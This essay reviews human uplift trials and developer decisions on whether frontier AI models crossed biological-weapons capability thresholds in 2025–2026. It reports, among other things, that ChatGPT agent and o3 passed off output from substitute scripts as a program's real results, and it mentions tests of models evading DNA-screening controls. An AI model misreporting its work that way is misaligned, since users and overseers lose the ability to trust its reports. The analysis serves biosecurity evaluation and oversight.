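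On one task, a long virology design problem, novices with models did no better than those without, scoring 53 percent against 58 percent. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed much of the models' advantage. The result is not very reliable, because the participants' instructions were missing a section and the models sometimes refused to help. Still, it suggests that much of the models' help on other tasks may have come from finding the right information.

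### Novices at the laboratory bench

The first bench trials were very small. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people attempt basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet laboratory. Over three days, they tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a human protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which may have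 hidden some of the difference.

The research group Active Site ran by far the largest bench trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked through five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, using harmless substitutes. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants had a well-equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

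The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with almost anything from a large reduction in success to a large increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would miss a real doubling of the odds of success nearly two times out of three.

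The secondary results somewhat favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It is still probably the best available estimate of how much the models of mid-2025 help with lab work.

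OpenAI has also published laboratory work, though not an uplift trial. Its *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes working with the start-up Red Queen Bio to have GPT-5 improve a harmless DNA-cloning procedure. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explains that scientists carried out the model's proposals and reported the results, and the model then suggested further changes. This tests whether the model's ideas work when skilled scientists carry them out, but does not show whether a beginner could have done so or how the scientists would have done without the model.

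The table compares the main trials.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Weapons-specific? | Result with and without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, models of 2023 | 45, in 15 teams | Written attack plan | Yes | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 100 | Written tasks about creating a threat | Yes | Slight gain, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Written acquisition plan, up to two days | Yes | 63% and 25% of marks |
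| Gupta and colleagues | About 140 for biology | Written attack plan | Yes | No material uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer, up to 13 hours | Partly | About 17% and 5% accuracy |
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 | Basic laboratory procedures | No | No uplift seen |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Bacterial protein production, three days | No | 3 of 5 and 1 of 5 on first attempt |
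| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Five laboratory tasks, eight weeks | No | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the core tasks |

A positive result in one of the bench trials would show that a model helps novices with laboratory work. It would be evidence about weapons only to the extent that a lack of the same skills holds attackers back. The clearest benefit in the Active Site trial was in keeping cells alive, which is a routine task in laboratory biology.

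A better attack plan is closer to what the thresholds describe, but it does not show that the model has a special aptitude for weapons, because a model that is good at finding, checking and organising information would improve a plan for almost anything. None of the planning trials appears to have included a similarly difficult task unrelated to weapons, so nobody can tell how much of the uplift was general. Zhang and colleagues come closest to making that comparison, because their problems ranged from everyday molecular biology to human pathogens. Their novices did better with models on seven of the eight problem sets, which suggests broad scientific help.

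### Why written plans and bench work give different answers

Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times in its planning trial, which used Claude Opus 4. Active Site found no significant effect in its trial, where Claude Opus 4 was one of the available models. Scoring explains part of the difference, because a plan earns marks for each good section, while a cloned piece of DNA is either correct or not. The models looked more useful when Hong and colleagues counted intermediate steps, which is more like giving partial marks.

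In a written trial, the model can also do much of the work itself. Zhang and colleagues found signs that participants' answers often contained text written by a model. On many of their tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so even at a computer the novices missed some of the help available. Novices lose more of that help in the lab, where they also have to carry out the advice by hand.

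Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words. Participants in both halves of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to avoid contaminating them. When Romero-Severson and colleagues tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio, it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

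In the DNA-assembly task, people with models submitted their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A more accurate model would help with that, but perhaps less with clumsy technique. In cell culture, how much people used the models made no detectable difference to their success, but many may not have been using them well, since 40 percent never uploaded an image.

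A trial cannot detect much uplift if nearly everyone succeeds without help, as in Anthropic's pilot, or if almost nobody succeeds at all, as with Active Site's core tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that very few people can complete unaided, divided into sections that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one. They also recommend focusing less on statistical significance and more on observing how the model helps. But a company that has to decide whether uplift is "significant" still needs an estimate of its size.

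Bench trials also leave out parts of an attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But it gave participants only 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, whereas Anthropic assumed up to a year in its 2025 threshold. With more time, more people in both groups would probably succeed, but it is hard to guess whether the gap between the groups would widen.

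### What the internet-only group stands for

In trials, researchers approximate a threshold's baseline by blocking the comparison group's access to chatbots and AI search summaries. This comes reasonably close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools and closer to Google DeepMind's baseline without generative AI.

An internet-only control group fits Anthropic's 2023 baseline less well, because chatbots already existed then. If chatbots belong in the baseline, an internet-only group is too weak a comparison and makes the uplift look larger than it was. The error is probably small, since RAND's trial detected no benefit from 2023 models, though it was too small to rule one out.

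Other differences between an internet-only group and a real novice of 2021 could bias the result either way. Today's internet has newer tutorials than it did in 2021, and participants may remember what a chatbot taught them before the trial. Both would help the internet-only group and make the uplift look smaller. But Active Site banned participants from emailing anyone or posting questions on forums, which a novice in 2021 could have done. Asking someone who knows the technique is one of the main alternatives to asking a model, so the ban may have made the models look more useful than they would be outside the trial.

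A moving baseline requires a different trial, in which the comparison group has an existing model. In Anthropic's tests, participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, but only 1.5 times as high as those with Claude Sonnet 4. The second comparison is rough, because Anthropic tested an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a moving baseline to automated tests. It assesses whether Beam, a model anyone can download, adds risk beyond what comparable open models already pose, and compares its biology scores with those of 12 other open models. On text-only virology troubleshooting questions, Beam scored 52 percent, Kimi K3, one of the other open models, scored 50.5 percent, and human experts scored 21.1 percent. Beam could still cross a threshold with a frozen baseline, because both models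 could be far more helpful than the internet of 2021.

### The sceptical reading and its expiry date

Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They tabulated only four trials, three of which had involved the contractor Gryphon Scientific. They pointed out that information is only an early part of an attack, which still requires skills, equipment and materials, and they cited estimates that perhaps 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain from information to harm, and to pay more attention to specialised biological tools than to general-purpose models.

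Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which develops language models, but the paper's criticisms of the early trials are fair. Its conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because a small trial that finds no significant effect does not show that the effect is small.

By September 2026, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares could draw on the larger trials for *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). They conclude that uplift is real but mainly affects work at a computer, and that hands-on skill is still a substantial barrier. They warn against directly comparing figures from different trials, since a multiplier for quiz answers and one for laboratory success measure different things. They also suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial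 of complete beginners could understate the uplift for the better-qualified people whom the novice thresholds also cover.

Chan and colleagues also report a counter-argument from another analysis, which contends that researchers have exaggerated the barrier of tacit knowledge and that current models can accurately guide someone through a complete and hazardous virology procedure. A novice with accurate guidance may still fail to carry out the procedure, and this is the step where Active Site's participants struggled. But the internet-only participants in Anthropic's pilot did surprisingly well, and the success rate in Active Site's cell-culture task was high. These results suggest that some bench skills are easier to learn than experts assume.

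The usual reply to the sceptics is that their evidence is out of date. Anthropic argues this about RAND's result, on the grounds that models improved substantially between late 2023 and mid-2025. The same objection now applies to Active Site's trial, which ended in August 2025 and was published in February 2026. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

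This objection applies more to negative results than to positive ones. If an old model clearly helped novices, a newer and more capable one very probably would too, so a positive finding stays useful. A negative finding loses value with each new release. A developer that wants to use a bench trial to show that a model hasn't crossed the novice threshold would therefore need the result soon after finishing the model, but Romero-Severson and colleagues say such studies can take months to plan and run.

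The age of a trial is still not evidence of what a new one would find. If Active Site's participants failed mainly because the models gave them bad sequences, a new trial with today's models could have a very different result. Better models would make less difference if the main problem was that participants handled cells badly. Laboratory automation could eventually reduce that problem too. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions from one of OpenAI's 2025 models, although a novice would still need access to the robot.

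## What the records of the 2025 decisions show

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each announced extra biological safeguards for a leading model. None of them had shown that its model could help a novice through every step of making a weapon, so they must have acted on something less than proof. Their tests may have found evidence specific to weapons. The models may simply have improved at reasoning and searching, which made them better at biology and many other subjects. Or the companies may have already built the safeguards, which made it easier to be cautious.

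### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided to give its "next, most advanced model", which became Opus 4, stronger safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them. It made this decision after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, though Sonnet 3.7 was still far enough below the novice threshold to do without the safeguards. Anthropic wanted them running before its policy required them and expected to need practice in operating them. At launch, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

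Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the need for the safeguards because of Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" over Sonnet 3.7 on key evaluations. Some outside testers also told the company that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. That remark is hard to weigh because Anthropic's account of the decision does not name the testers or explain what was different.

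Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day. An internal team tested several versions of each model from different stages of training and compiled all the scores in a report. A second team reviewed and criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. Most of the tests could only rule out danger, so as a model improved, Anthropic was likely to lose the ability to rule it out well before it had proof of danger.

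The results most specific to weapons barely changed. Biosecurity staff at Deloitte had written 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was a model matching or beating experts on 27 of them. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considers the human grading unreliable, so the drop means little, but there was no sign of a rise. SecureBio tested whether models could get DNA orders past safety screening, and no Claude model completed the whole task.

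Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 3.7 on two long virology tasks, in which a model works as an agent on both sequence design and laboratory planning. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50 percent would count towards ruling out the novice threshold, a score above 80 percent would count towards ruling it in, and a score in between would mean more testing. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task, which counted towards ruling the threshold in, and 72 percent on the other. However, the 83 percent was the best of five attempts, and Anthropic evidently did not think one task was enough, since it said it had not determined the model's status. Most of the improvement came from sequence design, which is also a routine skill in molecular biology.

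Deloitte's specialists spent three days testing what the models would tell an attacker. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. The results of the planning trial with human participants were consistent with this, as Opus 4's uplift came close to Anthropic's lower threshold.

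### Why Claude Sonnet 4 went without the safeguards

Sonnet 4 is a useful comparison because the same company tested it at the same time, with largely the same tests, and released it without the new safeguards.

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 15.4 | 16.6 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 39 | 22 | 22 |
| Creative biology questions | 37% | 45% |
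| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| First long virology task | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | 63.5% | 72% |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored close together on software and identically on the hacking challenges. If general ability of this kind had been decisive, Anthropic would have had little reason to treat them differently. Their knowledge of weapons was also identical, as far as Deloitte's questions measured it. They differed on long, practical biology tasks. Opus 4 was also ahead on three of the four ordinary laboratory skills Anthropic took from LAB-Bench, where it reached the human baseline and Sonnet 4 came near it. The creative biology scores are too uncertain to add much, with a margin of 8 points on each.

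The gap is therefore narrower than "general competence" but broader than "aptitude for weapons". Opus 4 was better at completing long biology tasks, some of them harmful. In its summary, Anthropic mentions virus acquisition and its expert testers' observations, but also "enhanced tool use and agentic workflows", which help with almost any long task.

Anthropic says it ruled out the novice threshold for Sonnet 4, but the virology tasks alone do not support that conclusion. Ruling out the threshold required scores below 50 percent, and both of Sonnet 4's scores were higher, in the range where Anthropic had said it would investigate further. Anthropic also had evidence from other tests. Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4, and in the planning trial, people who used an early version of Sonnet 4 gained much less than those who used Opus 4. Anthropic planned more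 analysis but did not expect it to change the conclusion.

Before testing its next top model, Anthropic had also promised to apply the safeguards to it. That model was Opus 4, so it would have received the safeguards whatever its test results, whereas Anthropic would have needed a reason to apply them to Sonnet 4. Readers therefore cannot treat the two decisions as one neutral rule applied to two sets of scores.

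### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and write long reports. It was the first product the company treated as High in biology. OpenAI concedes in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Its written tests support that. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, and every model in the comparison, including the much older GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40 percent. The agent got the best result so far on ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in published laboratory procedures, but it scored below both the 54 percent expert baseline and the median expert's 42 percent. OpenAI had previously published a higher score, 43 percent, for o3, its earlier reasoning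 model, with web browsing. It then removed more cases in which a model might have found the answer online, and o3's score fell below the agent's.

No model reached OpenAI's cutoff of 80 percent on the unpublished test of tacit knowledge. But all of them beat 63 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and OpenAI later used that kind of cutoff for its other novice tests. If it had used that cutoff here, older models would have passed as well, so the result depended more on the choice of cutoff than on anything new about the agent.

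Eight people from SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of the agent. They judged it better than o3 on tasks that depended on finding and combining many sources, and roughly equal to o3 on other tasks. On 25 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent answered the ones o3 could already answer and failed the ones o3 usually failed. But on ten very difficult biology questions that depended mainly on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

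That is suggestive, but ten questions are very few. An agent no better than o3, with a 15 percent chance on each question, would still get four or more right about 5 percent of the time. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 typically got wrong, so an equally able model with different weaknesses could be expected to beat o3 on them. SecureBio's hands-on work is more convincing evidence for the same conclusion. Two virologists spent about ten hours with the agent and found that it could locate obscure publications, cite them accurately, and handle background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request.

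The agent performed unevenly on practical computer tasks. It was nearly perfect at a common DNA design exercise. It partly succeeded at a task that tests whether a model can get around controls on obtaining pathogens, avoiding an error that usually stopped earlier models. Like o3, it wrote substitute scripts when it could not get a biological design program to run and passed off their output as the program's results, which a novice would have had trouble noticing.

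OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use the agent for three to five hours each. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and they judged its answers to questions to be close to a specialist's. It did less well at carrying out tasks itself. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgment. Someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology would still lack practical skill, and the agent's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person.

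The experts saw the least benefit for novices, which is awkward because OpenAI's threshold seems to be mainly about them. Its wording covers anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which could include a graduate student. The experts did add that the real threat would come from a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

For the novel-weapons threshold, specialists from Signature Science tried to use the model to design new threats. They rated none of the sessions as Critical. The model could summarise published work well, but it did not significantly help them design anything new that was both feasible and dangerous.

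### The argument that small gains add up

OpenAI had no single result to cite, so it argued that recent improvements that might each look minor could together push a model over the High threshold. It described its earlier models as "already on the cusp" of High.

The logic is sound if the baseline is fixed. Suppose a developer regards an uplift of 4 percentage points over the tools of 2021 as meaningful, and each new model adds 0.7 points. The fifth model provides 3.5 points, and the sixth crosses the threshold with 4.2, although it improved no more than the others. Anthropic had a similar worry about small steps on its creative biology test. Because of what it called a "frog-boiling effect", it would not treat a score close to the previous model's as strong evidence of safety.

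Applying the argument to a real model is harder. OpenAI has never published how much each model improved in a common unit, or how far its earlier models were from the threshold, so outsiders cannot check whether the improvements add up to a crossing. The agent also showed no improvement on virology troubleshooting, and its gain in biology seems to have come mostly from search. Even if capabilities do rise steadily, the argument shows only that some model in the series must cross the threshold, not which one. It would have applied nearly as well to o3 or to the agent's successor.

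A month earlier, OpenAI had forecast that "upcoming AI models" would reach High in biology. It had also added early versions of the safeguards to o3 and other models that it still considered below the threshold, and was using them to fix problems in its human review. The agent was the next major release. By July, OpenAI had a public prediction, working safeguards and a slightly better model, so it needed little further evidence to make the decision. It would be unfair to call the forecast self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its models to reach a threshold ought to prepare for it.

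### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4

Google DeepMind reached a similar position two weeks later. Its framework includes an "alert threshold", a warning level below the capability threshold that gives the company time to investigate. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to set off this alert for the novice threshold. The company needed further study to determine whether the model had reached the threshold itself. Because it couldn't rule this out, it released the model with additional safeguards as a precaution.

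Of the three companies, Google DeepMind is the most direct about the role of general ability. It gives the results of expert probing and "the model's general capabilities" as its two main reasons for the alert. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios as an attacker with few resources, then estimated how much the model would raise the chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but thought the model provided substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

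Deep Think is also the clearest case of a model that came closer to a biological threshold through general progress. Google DeepMind describes it as an enhanced reasoning model that considers several hypotheses at once. The company lists additional training in multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving, and says it gave the model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. It lists nothing about biology. Deep Think scored 60.7 percent on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 31.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 34.8 percent on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 21.6 percent. It also beat the company's earlier models on every set of biology and chemistry questions in the model card. Google DeepMind says it ran the full set of danger tests because of "exceptional differences" from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models.

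The case is not conclusive, because the company reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the reasoning training. Better reasoning also did not help everywhere, since the model was about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro at machine-learning research. Outside testers found that its answers about CBRN weapons contained inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would spot, much as earlier models' answers had. An attacker without expertise would therefore gain less from such answers than their technical detail suggests.

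xAI gave the shortest explanation. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company says that it deployed topic-specific filters because of the model's "strong dual-use biological capabilities", and its evidence consists of public benchmarks. On text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4 scored 60 percent through xAI's programming interface and 71 percent in the consumer version, against 22.1 percent for human experts. Even the lower figure is four times the 15 percent that xAI had earlier given as an example of a cut-off.

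xAI did not say that Grok 4 had crossed or might have crossed a capability threshold. It warned that a high score shows a greater ability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk", and judged the overall risk of misuse to be low with its safeguards in place. No trial with people and no expert probing supports the decision in the card. If xAI's account is complete, scores on tests of knowledge and troubleshooting were enough by themselves for it to add filters.

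### How people responded at the time

Company staff sometimes made stronger statements than those in the official documents. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying of someone trying to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI calling the risk "very real". Barak also said that OpenAI could not be sure the model enabled a novice to do severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

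Those two statements are compatible, but news reports did not always distinguish them. Nolan writes that the High classification means the model can meaningfully help novices create known threats, which is the capability the threshold describes. Later in the same report, Nolan says that OpenAI had decided only to treat the model as if it had that capability.

Specialists mostly supported the decisions. Writing for the nonprofit NTI, Teran praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence of risk. Teran's open questions were about the safeguards, such as how well they would resist determined users and how legitimate researchers would get access. Ho and Berg had defended Anthropic's precaution a month earlier.

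Obsolete complained that Anthropic had not fully kept a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4, the next level of its system, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy containing that commitment in October 2024, and that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted that, but pointed out that the detailed warning tests from the original commitment were still missing. The dispute has little bearing on whether Opus 4 was dangerous, but it shows that Anthropic wrote and could revise the rules under which it judged the model.

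*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, notes that until about three months earlier, companies had defended their models by saying the models lacked dangerous abilities, and that four of the companies now relied on safeguards instead. Before the change, the blog had argued that the companies' test reports did not support their reassurances about biology. If that is right, the 2025 decisions partly corrected earlier overconfidence and did not require much change in the models.

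The post criticizes the safeguards more harshly than the designations. It reports reasonable published evidence for Anthropic's and OpenAI's protections against misuse but almost no information about Google DeepMind's, and it describes xAI's claims as dubious.

### What tipped the decisions

The weapons-specific evidence is strongest for Opus 4. It did better than Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial and on virology tasks about acquiring a pathogen, and specialists reported higher risk from it than from Sonnet 4. But the improvement appeared in tests that demanded long, well-organised biological work, and not in the questions about weapons themselves. For ChatGPT agent, the weapons-specific evidence consists of SecureBio's observations, partial success on one acquisition task and the ratings of seven experts. OpenAI did not try to justify the designation on that evidence alone,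 and doing so would be hard. However, some of the relevant evidence is secret, because Anthropic withholds certain CBRN thresholds and results and Google DeepMind withholds the details of its scenarios.

General progress explains more, if we specify which abilities improved. ChatGPT agent was about level with o3 at hacking and no better at software engineering or AI research, so its advantage was in searching and combining sources. Deep Think's advantage was in reasoning, and Opus 4's was partly in using tools over long tasks. These abilities are useful throughout science, and in each case they seem to have improved the model's performance on dangerous biology too.

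General ability cannot explain why some equally able models were not treated as crossing a threshold. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, yet OpenAI classed o4-mini as below High. The two companies used different tests and different burdens of proof. Anthropic's policy required it to act if it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and Anthropic later described the Opus 4 decision in those terms. OpenAI's framework had no such rule, so the company had more discretion over whether to take precautions with the agent.

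The readiness of the safeguards helps explain that choice. Anthropic had decided to use its safeguards before it knew whether it needed them, and OpenAI had spent more than a year working on its safeguards and had already tried them on weaker models. Google DeepMind's security already met the level its framework recommended for the threshold, so it mainly had to add protections against misuse. Treating a model as dangerous is much less of a burden for a company in this position than for one that would have to delay the release for months to build safeguards.

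But caution had drawbacks. In one test that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, about a third of the material its second-stage monitor flagged as dangerous was harmless. Anthropic expected its classifiers to block some legitimate requests and moderately increase its computing costs. And if readiness alone had decided the matter, the companies would have made more designations. Anthropic could have put its classifiers on Sonnet 4, and OpenAI could have rated o3 High, since it already had early safeguards running. Neither company did so, which suggests that the test results still affected their decisions.

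The readiness of the safeguards probably explains the timing of the decisions better than it explains which models the companies chose. Because the safeguards were ready, each company needed less evidence, and modest gains in general biological work were enough. The documents support this interpretation best for ChatGPT agent, where OpenAI comes close to stating it. For Opus 4, the weapons-related tests may have played a larger role, and the documents for Grok 4 contain too little detail to tell.

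A clearer answer would require a case in which a developer had a model with similar results but no safeguards ready. That developer would have had to postpone the release or argue that the model was below the threshold, and its choice would show how strongly the evidence could support caution when caution meant a delay. None of the four companies has described being in that position in 2025.

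## Which models have crossed since 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI forecast that its own upcoming models would reach High in biology (Fortune, 2025). If general scientific progress is enough for a model to cross the novice threshold, cheaper models and other companies' models should have crossed it too, and it should have become rare for a developer to conclude that a strong scientific assistant was below it.

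The table shows where developers have placed their models. "Treated as above" means a precautionary designation.

| Date | Model | Position on the novice threshold | Developer's reason or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | Below | Later described as "on the cusp" |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Treated as above | Anthropic could not rule it out |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Below | Anthropic considered it ruled out |
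| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as above | No definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Undecided, with safeguards added | Reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Treated as above | Same precaution as for ChatGPT agent |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b (open weights) | Below | Fell short of High even after adversarial fine-tuning |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Below | Limited weapons risk in testing |
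| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below | Advice rarely complete or detailed enough |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably above | Specific, usable information that saves even experts time |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Above | Meets CB-1 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as above | Three of four tests above their indicative thresholds |
| By August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as above | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities |
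| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Treated as above | Three of four tests; laboratory studies might change this |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Above | "Meet" the High threshold |

Differences in OpenAI's wording do not always reflect differences in evidence. In the summary of its GPT-6 Astra assessment, OpenAI writes that the model "reaches" High, but in the detailed discussion it says only that it treats the model as High as a precaution. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, uses "meet", which may be the same shorthand, so the verb alone is not enough to conclude that OpenAI has now proved that the model reaches High.

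Anthropic seems to have grown more certain about its strongest models. It said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. By April 2026, according to the outside summary *CB Threat Models*, Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because it saves experts substantial time and is good at combining knowledge from different fields. Combining knowledge this way is a general scientific skill, and saving experts time could be too.

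The designations are also not fully independent. After a company has put one flagship model above the threshold, it would need a good reason to put the next one below it. OpenAI has used the same four novice tests throughout 2026, and suspects that two of them no longer distinguish between strong models. Six designations based on those tests are much weaker support for the prediction than six separate studies would be.

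### From the flagship to the free version

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High in biology. OpenAI says Terra and Luna are the first smaller, faster members of a model family to receive a High designation in any category.

The blog Tokenfeed had already reported a similar first for GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for quick answers. The two claims are compatible if Instant was a fast way of running a large model, and OpenAI does describe Luna as smaller than Instant. Either way, OpenAI's quick models reached High some time after its slower reasoning models did.

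The tests barely distinguished the three model sizes. All three models passed the virology test and failed ProtocolQA, which covers published laboratory procedures. On the tacit-knowledge test, the mid-priced Terra outscored the flagship Sol when refusals were counted as correct answers. The older GPT-5.5 beat all three on that test and on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI attributes this to saturation and chance. Because scores don't consistently rise with larger or newer models, they cannot show where in the range a model becomes useful to a novice trying to make a weapon. Luna's designation may reflect real ability, or it may reflect tests that almost any recent model would pass.

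A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions of Sol and Luna, announced a new default model for free ChatGPT users. This is apparently Luna, since paying users get Sol. OpenAI again treated both as High. The new models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which was already High according to Tokenfeed, so free users probably had a High model before the change.

OpenAI adjusts its safeguards to what each model can do, so models with the same "High" label can have different protections. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity while it writes an answer, and it lists these for Sol and Terra but not for Luna. This seems reasonable if Luna is less dangerous, but outsiders can no longer infer much from "High" about how strictly OpenAI guards a model.

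Anthropic also applies different restrictions to models above the threshold. It released one model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with additional safeguards in Fable 5 that block work in high-risk fields such as biology. When a Fable 5 user asks about virology, toxicology or molecular design, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 5. It treats both Fable 5 and Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so crossing the novice threshold cannot be the reason only Opus 5 may answer. Anthropic's reason is that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks. The company admits that this arrangement leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology and drug development, and says it is working on access for trusted researchers.

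A designation also does not guarantee that the safeguards are always on. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biological classifiers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed those safeguards, until April 2026. Webull reports that Anthropic found no evidence of misuse and fixed the problem, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. SecureBio found a different weakness in an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. With the separate classifiers switched off, the model refused only 2 percent of requests for help in evading DNA screening, while previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request.

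### Models that stayed below

The clearest exceptions are small models. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 without the ASL-3 protections, saying that it posed only limited risks of helping with CBRN weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model released about two weeks earlier, had those protections. Anthropic described Haiku 4.5 as similar to Sonnet 4 at coding, and Sonnet 4 was also below the threshold, so the decisions on Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 are at least consistent. Such exceptions may be temporary, because if a small model takes five months to match a mid-sized one, a later small model will presumably match Sonnet 4.5 before long.

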